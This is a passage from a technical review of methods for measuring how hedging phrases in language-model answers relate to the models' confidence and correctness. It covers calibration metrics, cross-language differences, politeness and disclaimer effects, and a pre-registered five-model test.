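A table also needs a rule for sentences with several hedges. Duan and colleagues average the values, citing a 1995 review in which the psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten reported that listeners tend to settle on a value in the middle. Averaging can give a different result from counting hedges. Adding "I think" (0.63) to "it's possible" (0.46) doubles the number of hedges but raises the sentence's confidence from 0.46 to 0.55.

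Language-model researchers have often relied on a much smaller source, a 2019 web survey by Karle Flanagan and Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider. It had 123 participants and covered 18 phrases, including "highly likely", "probably" and "about even". At least two teams used it to check AI judges that rate decisiveness. Tao and colleagues argue that 18 phrases are too few to represent how models hedge, so they built a larger dataset.

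### Training a mapper

Tao and colleagues took 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. They gave four models each question with its correct answer and asked for 50 sentences stating that answer, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to refusal. They sampled 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences. Five crowdworkers rated how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100, ignoring whether it was true.

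Many of the ratings were careless. Some workers gave 100 to refusals such as "I can't definitively answer that", which they had been told to rate 0. Tao and colleagues identified workers who consistently followed that instruction, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their ratings at each level. They then discarded every rating, from any worker, that was more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level. This left 12,762 of 50,000 ratings. The 1,622 sentences with at least three remaining ratings became the test set.

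The mapper is a small language model, DistilRoBERTa, with an added layer that outputs one number. Tao and colleagues trained one version on the intended levels, with refusals as 0 and high confidence as 1, and another on human ratings of sentences that were not selected for the test set. They compared both with OpenAI models prompted to score the same sentences. The typical errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

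| Method | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 7 |
| Mapper trained on intended levels | 9 |
| GPT-5, asked directly for a confidence score | 14 |
| GPT-5, with an earlier team's decisiveness prompt | 17 |

The mapper is also much faster and cheaper. It scored a full run of SimpleQA answers in 1.3 seconds on a local machine, while GPT-5 with the decisiveness prompt took over ten minutes and cost about $3.

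The comparison probably makes the mapper look better than it is, for two reasons. First, only a quarter of the ratings passed the filter, when about two thirds should have if all the workers had rated like the reliable ones. The test set therefore consists of sentences that people read much as intended, which are the easiest to score. Second, the decisiveness prompt gives refusals a score of 1.0, because a refusal makes no claim that could be doubted, whereas the crowdworkers had to give them 0. The test set has only 11 refusals, but an error of 100 points on each would add 68 to the mean squared error, which was 278 for GPT-5.

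The test set also provides little evidence about confident sentences, which are what models mostly write when nobody asks them to hedge. About 61% of its sentences are at the moderate level and only 4% are at the high level.

Tao and colleagues then used the mapper to score the models' own answers to SimpleQA. When they simply asked Claude Sonnet 4 the questions, its wording had an ECE of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.62. When they told it to hedge if uncertain, these improved to 0.20 and 0.82. GPT-5 hardly changed, with an ECE of 0.47 both times. (The ECE figures leave out refusals, while the AUROC figures count them as zero confidence.) A mapper's results can therefore depend heavily on the prompt that produced the text.

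Training a model to map hedged sentences to confidence scores takes many examples. Terranova and colleagues had only 560 rated sentences, in seven languages. They got the best results by averaging the scores of the rated sentences most similar to each new one, with a mean error of 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.152 for a small fine-tuned model and 0.183 for a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

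### What a sentence without hedges is worth

Every method must assign a value to plain statements such as "The meeting happened in South Carolina." Tables of phrases have no entry for them, and the other evidence conflicts. Tao and colleagues' training labels treat plain statements as high confidence, with a value of 1, but their crowdworkers rated one such sentence between 70 and 85, averaging 78, and rated a sentence beginning "I'm positive that" at about 90. Sadi and colleagues, in the coding scheme described earlier, put plain statements at the middle of three levels. However, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) note in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that people tend to rely on plain answers even more than on answers with boosters.

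This choice can decide the result of a calibration test. Suppose model A gives 100 answers. Fifty say "probably", which the researcher maps to 0.70, and 60% of those are right. The other fifty have no hedge, and 70% of those are right. The hedged answers have a gap of 0.10. If the researcher reads the absence of a hedge as 0.95, the plain answers have a gap of 0.25, and the ECE is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.175

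If the researcher reads it as 0.75, the second gap shrinks to 0.05 and the ECE to 0.075, even though the model, its answers and its hedges are the same.

The choice can also reverse a comparison. Suppose that model B never hedges and gets 75 of its 100 answers right.

| Value for a plain statement | ECE of model A | ECE of model B | Better calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.250 | A |
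| 0.95 | 0.175 | 0.200 | A |
| 0.78 | 0.090 | 0.030 | B |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.000 | B |

The order changes at 0.90, so a researcher who sets the value at 0.95 would conclude that hedging improves calibration, and one who uses the crowdworkers' 0.78 would conclude the opposite. It is safer to report the ECE for a range of values, and to give the accuracy of hedged and plain answers separately so that readers can apply their own values.

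AUROC is less sensitive to this choice. For model A it is 0.55 at every value above 0.70. At exactly 0.70 the plain answers tie with the hedged ones and AUROC falls to 0.5. Below 0.70 the plain answers rank lower than the hedged ones.

### Phrases as distributions

A single number for "likely" hides the disagreement Kent and Beyth-Marom found. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each phrase a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. Its mean is α / (α + β), and for a given mean the curve gets narrower as α + β grows. "Maybe" could be Beta(2, 2), which peaks at 0.5 and falls evenly on both sides. For their study of medical reports, Wang and colleagues fitted the curves to a survey of how radiologists interpret the phrases they use.

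Ordinary ECE puts each answer into one confidence group. A curve usually covers several groups, so Wang and colleagues divide each answer among them:

1. For answer n and group b, find the share of the phrase's curve that lies within the group. Call this weight w_nb.
2. Calculate the group's accuracy as a weighted average: accuracy_b = Σ w_nb y_n / Σ w_nb, where y_n is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
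3. Calculate the group's confidence with the same weights, using the mean of the part of each curve that lies within the group.
4. Add up the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the N answers: ECE = Σ (W_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, where W_b is the total of the weights in group b.

If every curve shrinks to a single point, each weight becomes 0 or 1 and the formula gives the ordinary ECE.

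The two versions can give very different results for the same answers. Suppose a model says "maybe" 100 times and is right 50 times. If "maybe" is fixed at 0.5, the ECE is zero. If "maybe" is instead a Beta(2, 2) distribution and confidence is split into two groups at 0.5, half of each answer goes into each group. The average confidence is 0.3125 in the lower group and 0.6875 in the upper one, while the accuracy is 0.5 in both, so the ECE is 0.1875. Using more groups doesn't change this.

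That penalty makes sense as a measure of readers' error. Someone who reads "maybe" as 0.3 will underestimate how likely these answers are to be correct, and someone who reads it as 0.7 will overestimate it, so 0.1875 is a fair estimate of the average reader's error. But the penalty is an odd measure of the model's calibration, because the model used the word exactly as its average reading suggests. The two kinds of ECE should therefore not appear in the same comparison.

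Wang and colleagues applied the method to 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital. They treated the chest X-ray report in each pair as a prediction and the report on a more detailed CT scan as the truth. They also calculated a second ECE without fully certain predictions, which is one way to stop plain statements from dominating the result. The method can also be used to recommend changes in wording, such as replacing 30% of a radiologist's uses of "likely" with "maybe".

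A sentence can contain several hedges, and giving each phrase its own curve doesn't handle their combined effect. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) fits a Beta distribution to the whole statement. The mean is the average confidence readers perceive, and the concentration, α + β, measures how strongly they agree. A statement with a mean of 0.8 and a concentration of 20 sounds confident to nearly everyone. If the mean is the same but the concentration is 1, the statement sounds certain to many readers and doubtful to some.

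Yeh and colleagues also propose a score for single answers, called Faithfulness Divergence. It treats the distribution as a belief and measures how far learning whether the answer is right would shift that belief. A right answer adds 1 to α and a wrong one adds 1 to β. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) from the old belief to the new one, multiplied by the concentration. For a statement with a mean of 0.8 and a concentration of 5, the score is 0.12 if the answer is right and 1.63 if it is wrong. If readers agree more strongly, with a concentration of 20, a wrong answer scores 1.90. The score compares wording with the truth, not with the model's own confidence, so despite its name it does not measure faithful calibration.

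They use these distributions to rewrite answers. Their system estimates a distribution for an answer, corrects its mean using past accuracy, finds phrases with similar distributions, and has a language model rewrite the answer using those phrases as a guide. They report improvements of up to 58% in calibration and 66% in their faithfulness score. But the "readers" used to build the phrase list were AI models, which each scored every sentence three times. The concentration therefore measures how much AI models agree, and people may disagree about different phrases.

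### Where models and people differ

The title of Duan and colleagues' paper suggests that "very likely" means something different to a language model. To test this, they told models to include uncertainty phrases from a list in their answers. They then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values predicted, as well as possible, which answers were right. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on science exam questions:

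| Phrase | Human ratings | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The fitted values show how GPT-4o used the phrases, but don't directly measure how it would interpret them. The value of 0.00 for "likely" means that the fit worked best when the word counted as a sign of a wrong answer, not that GPT-4o takes it to mean "impossible". The values also look coarse, since "confident", "positive" and "sure" all have exactly 0.839, and "very likely" has the same 0.355 as "can" and "reasonable to assume". This suggests there was little data for each phrase. GPT-4o was also instructed to include such phrases, so it may have added some of them without expressing any particular level of confidence.

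Even so, the difference matters to anyone who uses a human table to predict errors. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the human values gave GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. The fitted values raised it to about 0.6.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* tests the opposite direction, from numbers to words. Nine models received lists of 100 simulated risk estimates, such as predictions of the chance of a flood. They had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for keeping its phrases in the right order and using the full range, and its choices differed from experts' reference values by only 0.08 on average. Most of the other models, many of them small, were off by 0.24 to 0.41.

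On the certainty of the prediction, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. All of them kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". The task may partly explain the low scores. For an event with a probability near one half, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 0.07 in the most uncertain case and 0.016 in the least, and a sensible person might describe both in the same way. When the experimenters scored the choices against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

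These results are consistent if knowing a word's usual meaning and using it accurately are separate abilities. GPT-5.4 chose nearly the same likelihood words as experts when it was given the probabilities, and GPT-5's readings of Tao and colleagues' sentences were typically within about 14 points of the human average. When a model answers a question, it isn't given probabilities to describe, and its hedges also depend on the prompt and its training. A table of human readings is therefore reasonable for estimating how certain a text sounds to readers, but predicting errors requires values derived from the model's own answers.

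### Differences between languages

A table built from English ratings may not work for other languages. Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers at four levels of confidence in seven languages. Seven to ten native speakers of each language then estimated the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to assign to each answer. On average, the English range was 0.39 to 0.61, the Italian 0.47 to 0.69 and the Japanese 0.34 to 0.60.

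The differences were largest at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least confident sentences higher than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers rated the most confident sentences lower. Some of this could be due to the sentences, because the model wrote a separate set in each language. Readers of the same language also disagreed. For 11% of the sentences, and 25% of the Japanese ones, their ranges fell into groups with a gap between them. One Japanese example was a double hedge meaning "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now." Some readers seem to have put it near zero and others at low to moderate confidence, which is a problem for any rule that averages hedges.

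Models also hedge at different rates in different languages. Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the same multiple-choice questions in five languages and express its confidence in each answer with a phrase. Crowdworkers rated the phrases as weak, moderate or strong. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases were weak. The share of strong phrases was 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. Linguists have found similar habits among human speakers. GPT-4o got 77% of the questions right in Japanese and 76% in Mandarin, so accuracy does not explain the gap. Anyone who judged its knowledge by counting hedges would wrongly conclude that it knew far less in Japanese.

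Terranova and colleagues tested calibration directly in 23 versions of open-weight models. Expected calibration error (ECE) was significantly lower in English than in every other language tested except French, averaged across models and confidence measures. Language still made a difference after they controlled for accuracy.

Rathi and colleagues also studied how people act on these phrases. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and showed them hard trivia questions in English and in their other language. Participants saw only the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on answers with boosters 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. They also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English.

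That may still be consistent with the lower ratings that Terranova and colleagues' Japanese speakers gave to confident sentences, because one study measured how sure the AI sounded and the other measured whether people would trust it. A reader who expects speakers to hedge out of habit may hear doubt in a sentence and rely on it anyway. A mapper trained on ratings of confidence can therefore be accurate in Japanese and still underestimate how much people rely on the text.

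## Checking for style, genre and politeness

People often hedge when they have no doubts. An employee who is certain that a plan will fail may tell the manager that it "might run into problems". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research showing that speakers hedge more with people of higher status and when the consequences are serious, and that hedging helps them avoid blame if they are wrong. Listeners seem to allow for this. In a 2006 experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common.

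Language models learn from text by people who hedge to be polite or to fit a style or genre, so a hedging score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

### Hedging as good manners

Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had GPT-5.6 Luna score texts from 0 to 4 on ten features of receptiveness. Five of these raise the overall score, including hedging, acknowledging the other person's perspective and inviting them to say more. The rubric's examples of hedging include "I think", "it seems" and "might". The word list from van Nuenen and Sachdeva counts "seems" and "might" as signs of doubt instead.

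Isley and colleagues set the weights of the ten features using human ratings of 2,860 texts. Each extra point of hedging added 0.107 to predicted receptiveness, almost as much as a point for emphasising agreement (0.117). They also took Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong and had a model rewrite them to be more receptive. The rewrites scored 1.50 standard deviations higher and kept the original verdict 97.9% of the time. The model was following a recipe that includes hedging, so someone using a hedge count to measure confidence would probably mistake part of this change for new doubt.

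Genre conventions can make a model hedge more on familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones. For *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on Classical Chinese. In those texts, officials often open with a formula such as "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model used markers of uncertainty at a rate of 8.3% on familiar questions and 3.5% on unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues call this result suggestive because the seven measurements behind it come from successive stages of a single training run.

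A model's wording can also depend on who is asking. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, described the same 19 mental-health cases to 41 models in the words of a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Prompts in a clinician's words got statements about drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder such as "risperidone (0.5-2 mg) has the best evidence", while those in a patient's or caregiver's words got vaguer ones, such as "sometimes doctors add a low-dose antipsychotic". The user's mood may also have an effect. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 study in which models explained probabilities less often when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious.

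### Fields, sections and speech

*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to check whether articles from eight journals used hedges and boosters when reporting results, and to rate the strength of each article's claims from 1 to 10. In most of the journals, nearly every article had hedges. Hedges were less common in *Electronics* and in *Fractal and Fractional*, a mathematics journal, perhaps because a proved theorem doesn't need them. Boosters were more common in the journals where hedges were rarer. Claims were strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences.

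These differences are plausible, but their size is uncertain. Full articles are so long that a yes-or-no question reveals little about how often authors hedge. As Thelwall points out, the model may also have judged certainty partly from the topic. He did not compare its ratings with human ones, because he wanted to know how a language model would read the articles.

Thelwall also had the model rate the main result separately in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, although the authors and evidence were the same. An AI summary could therefore match the certainty of an article's abstract and still seem overconfident next to its discussion. Conventions also change over time. Hedging in the journal *Science* declined between 1997 and 2021, according to a count of hedges in 2,652 articles that Thelwall cites.

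A topic's ordinary vocabulary can also raise a hedging score. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) combined two earlier lists into 536 clinical hedging terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of them express more uncertainty, 46 express more certainty and 104 are neutral. The neutral terms include "atypical", so a note about atypical cells could get a high score without weakening any claim.

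Speech has its own hedges, which tend to disappear in writing. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, compared transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos with three kinds of shortened versions. They counted formal hedges, such as *osoraku* ("probably"), separately from conversational ones, such as *kana* ("I wonder") and *nanka* ("kind of").

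| Shortened version | Conversational hedges | Formal hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Summary written by a model | Fell by about four fifths | Rose |
| Passages retrieved by a search system | Fell | No significant change |
| Health-related sentences, copied out | No significant change | No significant change |

The summaries seem more doubtful than the videos if only formal hedges are counted, and less doubtful if only conversational hedges are counted. Hedging falls sharply in the summaries when both lists are combined, but that may not mean the summaries sound more certain. *Nanka* is often a filler, and words of certainty were also rarer in the summaries in a separate dictionary count.

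### Disclaimers

Many hedging measures would count "I am not a doctor" and "Please consult a professional" as hedges, although neither weakens any particular claim. The first is a statement about the speaker, and the second is advice.

Flathers and colleagues found that 95% of models' answers to patients and caregivers recommended professional help, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. Disclaimers that the model was not qualified to give medical advice appeared in 14% and 6% of these answers, respectively. Some of the gap between audiences may be due to the wording of the cases, because the clinician's version always named the disorder, if there was one, and the other versions usually didn't. The differences between models were much larger. Twenty-one of the 41 models included the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%. For Qwen 3.8 Max, a later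 model from the same developer, the rate was between 0% and 4%, depending on who was asking. It seems very unlikely that the models' confidence differed nearly as much.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The share also depended heavily on topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

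Disclaimers may still be related to accuracy. When Sharma and colleagues tested models on medical images, the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. But this compares whole models, and newer models could be both more accurate and less likely to give disclaimers for unrelated reasons. It doesn't show that an answer with a disclaimer is more likely to be wrong.

### Genuine and performed uncertainty

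If some hedges express doubt and others are only for show, an obvious solution is to count them separately. Bakhshi (2026) tried this with two classes of marker in *Saying More Than They Know*.

- **Genuine markers** tie a claim to evidence or to a degree of confidence. They include modal verbs ("might", "must"), adverbs ("probably", "certainly"), phrases that limit the basis of a claim ("judging by the biopsy results") and words that indicate the type of evidence ("we measured", "suggests").
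- **Performed markers** sound uncertain without giving a reason. Some invoke complexity, as in "deeply nuanced". Others mention a condition or perspective without explaining it, as in "It depends on how one defines causation."

The genuine class includes boosters such as "certainly", so it is not a list of hedges.

Bakhshi applied the scheme to 225 argumentative texts, with 75 each from human experts, human non-experts and language models. The human texts came mostly from magazines and websites and were all written before ChatGPT was released. The models wrote essays on questions drawn from the experts' texts.

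| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed markers per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| First row divided by second | 5.0 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Bakhshi's genuine-to-performed ratio | 0.267 | 0.172 | 0.217 |

The clearest result is that the models used performed markers twice as often as either human group. Bakhshi's ratio obscures this because, to avoid dividing by zero, he divides the genuine rate by the performed rate plus 1, and the performed rate is much smaller than 1. Doubling it from 0.057 to 0.114 lowers the ratio by only 5%. Dividing by the performed rate alone ranks the models last instead of in the middle. Bakhshi also interprets a ratio below 1 as meaning that performed markers outweigh genuine ones, but the experts average 0.267 with about five genuine markers for every performed one.

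His other main score, form-meaning divergence, multiplies the performed rate by the rate of rhetorical devices, such as lists of three, and divides the result by 1 plus the genuine rate. Both ornate prose and empty hedging can therefore raise it. The score averages 0.017 for models, 0.009 for experts and 0.012 for non-experts.

The comparison has other weaknesses. A language model applied the labels, without a systematic check against human coders. The prompt also told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have led the models to write that a question was complex.

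The text alone can't show whether uncertainty is genuine. One of Bakhshi's genuine examples is "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond to targeted therapy." This sentence would get the same label whether the model that wrote it had read a biopsy report or not. Conversely, "It depends on how one defines causation" is a precise claim if the writer then gives two definitions that lead to different answers.

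A reader can tell from the text whether the writer gives a reason for the doubt, so "specific" and "vague" would be better names for the two classes. Bakhshi says that his scheme measures surface markers, not the epistemic states behind them. To find out whether a model's hedges depend on its evidence, a researcher has to change the evidence, for example by supplying the biopsy report in one run and withholding it in another.

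### Five checks

The right result for each check depends on what is being measured. Counting polite hedges distorts a measure of the model's confidence, but may be correct when measuring how certain the text sounds.

| Check | Valid measure of correctness or the model's confidence | Valid measure of perceived certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare texts within one genre | Still tracks the target | Still tracks readers' ratings |
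| 2. Control for length | Still tracks the target | Still tracks readers' ratings |
| 3. Keep the content, change the tone | Stays the same | Changes as much as readers' ratings do |
| 4. Keep the tone, make the questions harder | Shows more doubt | Shows more doubt only if readers hear it |
| 5. Remove general disclaimers | Still tracks the target | Changes as much as readers' ratings do |

**Genre.** Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics questions and 100 sociology questions. It gets 10% of the mathematics answers and 40% of the sociology answers wrong, and by convention it hedges 10% and 60% of them. Within each subject, it hedges right and wrong answers equally often, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the hedges add no information about errors beyond the subject. But in the combined data, 25 of the 50 wrong answers and 45 of the 150 right ones contain a hedge, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. Treating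 every sociology answer as more doubtful than every mathematics answer would give 0.70.

**Length.** *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) checks for length effects by fitting a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from output length. A slope far from zero suggests a length effect. For Llama 3.1 8B, two common scores based on token probabilities fell as outputs got longer. Length effects matter most when length also affects how answers are graded. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that a bias shared by the score and the grader distorts AUROC in a consistent direction, so collecting more data doesn't help. One remedy is to subtract the line's prediction from each score and recalculate AUROC. This also removes some real signal if harder questions naturally get longer answers, so it is best to report AUROC both with and without the correction.

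Telling a model to be warmer can change what it concludes. Isley and colleagues compared each model's verdict on a user's own account of a conflict with its verdict on a neutral version. On their scale, 0.5 means no difference and higher scores mean the model was softer on the user. Telling the models to be receptive raised the score from 0.47 to 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.49 to 0.54 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the models instead answered first and then rewrote their answers, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50.

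The second method is therefore better for this check, with the model's confidence estimated before the rewrite. It still requires care, because rewrites of the Reddit comments could soften a firm verdict and still pass the test of whether they kept it. A simple hedge count will usually fail the tone check, and a larger change means a worse failure.

A test of whether hedging rises with difficulty should keep the prompt, format and topic the same while the questions get harder, and should use accuracy or agreement between samples to confirm that they are harder. Chen and colleagues' model used fewer hedging markers on unfamiliar questions, the opposite of what the test should find, although those questions also differed in style from the familiar ones. The effect of difficulty should then be compared with the effect of tone. If harder questions add 0.5 hedges per 100 words and a warmer tone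 adds 2, the score can't show which of two models is less sure unless their tone is the same.

**Disclaimers.** A sentence can be counted as a general disclaimer if it would fit equally well under any other answer on the same topic. By this rule, "I am not a doctor" is a disclaimer, while "This dose may be too high for a child" is a hedge on a specific claim. "I could be wrong" is borderline and should have its own category, because a model may add it to every answer or only to those it doubts. In *Curbside Chatbots*, human coders agreed fairly well on which answers had a "not a doctor" disclaimer (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79) but much less on which recommended a professional (0.39). If removing the disclaimers lowers AUROC to about 0.5, the hedges on individual claims were not helping to identify wrong answers.

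## Testing hedges against correct and wrong answers

It is easiest to test a hedging measure against correctness, because an answer key shows which answers are right. The results can still be misleading, often because of small decisions about which replies to count.

### Running the test

The procedure has four steps.

1. **Collect unprompted answers.** Put questions with known answers to the model without asking how sure it is. Asking for doubt can change the result, as it did when Tao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge if uncertain. Keep the rest of the prompt constant too. In a side experiment on medical questions, Sadi and colleagues found that answers grew by about 45% when the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher, and longer answers have more room for hedges.
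2. **Separate replies that don't answer.** A refusal or a request for clarification is neither right nor wrong, so it needs its own category. "I'm not sure which chief you mean, but probably Apache" does commit to an answer, so it stays in.
3. **Code the hedges blind.** Whoever codes the hedging should not know which answers are right. A rater who knows that an answer is wrong may hear doubt in a "generally" that would otherwise pass unnoticed.
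4. **Report more than one number.** Give the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers, with the number of answers in each group, then the AUROC, then risk against coverage.

Coverage is the share of questions for which the user gets an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. To plot one against the other, a researcher ranks the answers by doubt and withholds the most doubtful first. If the ranking is informative, risk falls as coverage falls. With a yes-or-no hedge code, the researcher can only withhold all the hedged answers at once. Researchers need both figures because a model can achieve a low risk by declining every hard question.

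### A pre-registered test of five models

Sadi and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and two versions of Gemma (3 27B and 4 31B). They pre-registered the study, filing their hypotheses, scoring rules and planned analysis before they scored any response. One hypothesis was that a model's answers still sound confident when they are wrong.

The 142 questions came from existing benchmarks. Seventy-eight were on general knowledge, mostly trivia. The other 64 were "niche" questions on medicine and law or from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Each question also had an underspecified version with the same answer key. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

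The models answered in late May 2026, with settings that removed most of the randomness from their output. Sadi and colleagues turned written reasoning off or set it to its lowest level, so the results don't cover hedges in reasoning traces, which predict errors better. They also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely". The request for concise answers may have discouraged hedging, since a hedge makes an answer longer.

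| Outcome | Clear questions | Underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked for clarification or refused | 1.7% | 33.7% |

When the key detail was missing, the models asked for it or refused about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, as one would expect of models whose benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Among the replies that gave an answer, the error rate rose from 39.1% with the detail to 52.0% without it. The missing detail was fairly clearly the cause, because in the 469 cases where a model answered both versions of a question, it went from right to wrong in 97 when the detail was removed and from wrong to right in only 20.

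Most wrong answers were worded neutrally, so readers had little warning of the errors. Of all the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge and only 2.1% had a booster such as "definitely". The coding scheme described earlier did not count "likely" as a hedge, so some of the answers counted as unhedged did contain a weak one.

The share of wrong answers that had no hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Gemma may also have hedged more of its right answers, so its hedges weren't necessarily more informative.

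Wrong answers to underspecified questions had a hedge 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for clear questions, a difference small enough to be chance. Right answers had a hedge 16.4% and 8.2% of the time. Combining these rates with the number of answers shows what a user could have learned from the wording:

| | Clear questions | Underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted answers | 698 | 471 |
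| Hedged answers that were wrong | 64% | 64% |
| Unhedged answers that were wrong | 35% | 49% |

A hedge indicated about the same chance of error in both cases, but unhedged guesses were wrong much more often than unhedged answers to clear questions. About a third of those clear-question answers were wrong, so a user who expected the same error rate from the guesses would have trusted them far too much.

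### A thousand answers

The overall gap between hedged answers (64.0% wrong) and unhedged ones (40.2% wrong) isn't useful, and scaling the results to 1,000 attempted answers shows why.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 109 | 62 | 171 | 64% |
| Unhedged | 334 | 495 | 829 | 40% |
| Total | 443 | 557 | 1,000 | 44% |

Hedging and errors are clearly associated. Among the wrong answers, 109 contained a hedge and 334 did not, compared with 62 and 495 among the right answers, which gives an odds ratio of 2.6. These answers are not independent, because five models answered the same questions and some questions were hard for all of them. Sadi and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects regression, which gives each question and each model its own baseline, and estimated an odds ratio of 2.45 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93, p = 0.0002).

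Now suppose that someone uses the hedges as a filter and discards the 171 hedged answers.

| Answers kept | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 44.3% |
| Only the unhedged ones | 829 | 40.3% |
| 829 chosen at random | 829 | 44.3% on average |
| The best possible 829 | 829 | 32.8% |

The filter lowers the error rate by four percentage points but discards 62 right answers. Coverage of the original 1,420 prompts falls from 82% to 68%. The hedges catch 109 of the 443 errors, but a filter would have to catch at least 382 to bring the error rate of the remaining answers below 10%, even if it discarded no right answers.

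Hedges are somewhat more useful for deciding what to check first. Someone who checks the 171 hedged answers finds 109 errors, compared with about 76 in a random sample of the same size. But the unhedged answers contain another 334 errors.

The p-value doesn't measure any of this, because it depends on the size of the study as well as the strength of the association. Ten times as many answers with the same percentages would give a far smaller p-value, but hedging would work no better as a filter. AUROC doesn't grow with the sample, and for this table it is 0.5 + (0.246 − 0.111) / 2, or about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues got 0.56 with their three-level code, so treating boosters as a separate level of confidence did not help.

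A hedging measure should also predict errors better than information available before the model answers. In this study, the error rate was 57.4% on niche questions and 34.0% on general ones. Those rates imply that question type alone predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.62. A user who distrusted every answer to a niche question would have told right answers from wrong ones better than a user who distrusted every hedged answer. This comparison slightly overstates how well question type predicts errors, because many of the niche questions were designed to trip models up.

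The 64% figure also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a better model gets only 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and still hedges about 25% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones. That gives about 25 hedged wrong answers and 100 hedged right ones, so a hedged answer is wrong 20% of the time, although the AUROC hasn't changed. Error rates for hedged answers from a weak model therefore can't be applied to a strong one.

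All five models in the study have published weights and are weaker than the leading closed models. Tao and colleagues reported 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4 when it wasn't asked to hedge, which suggests that closed models can do a little better. But they counted refusals as answers with zero confidence, which probably raised the figure.

### Checking the labels and the questions

The second step of the procedure, separating replies that don't answer, nearly failed in this study because both raters had marked requests for clarification as errors. Sadi and colleagues then reviewed all 468 factual replies that contained clarification or refusal language, with help from an AI assistant. They relabeled 247 as abstentions, 238 of which were replies to underspecified questions. Replies that offered a candidate answer kept their labels. The published data include the original label for every relabeled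 reply. The new figures replace those released before the audit.

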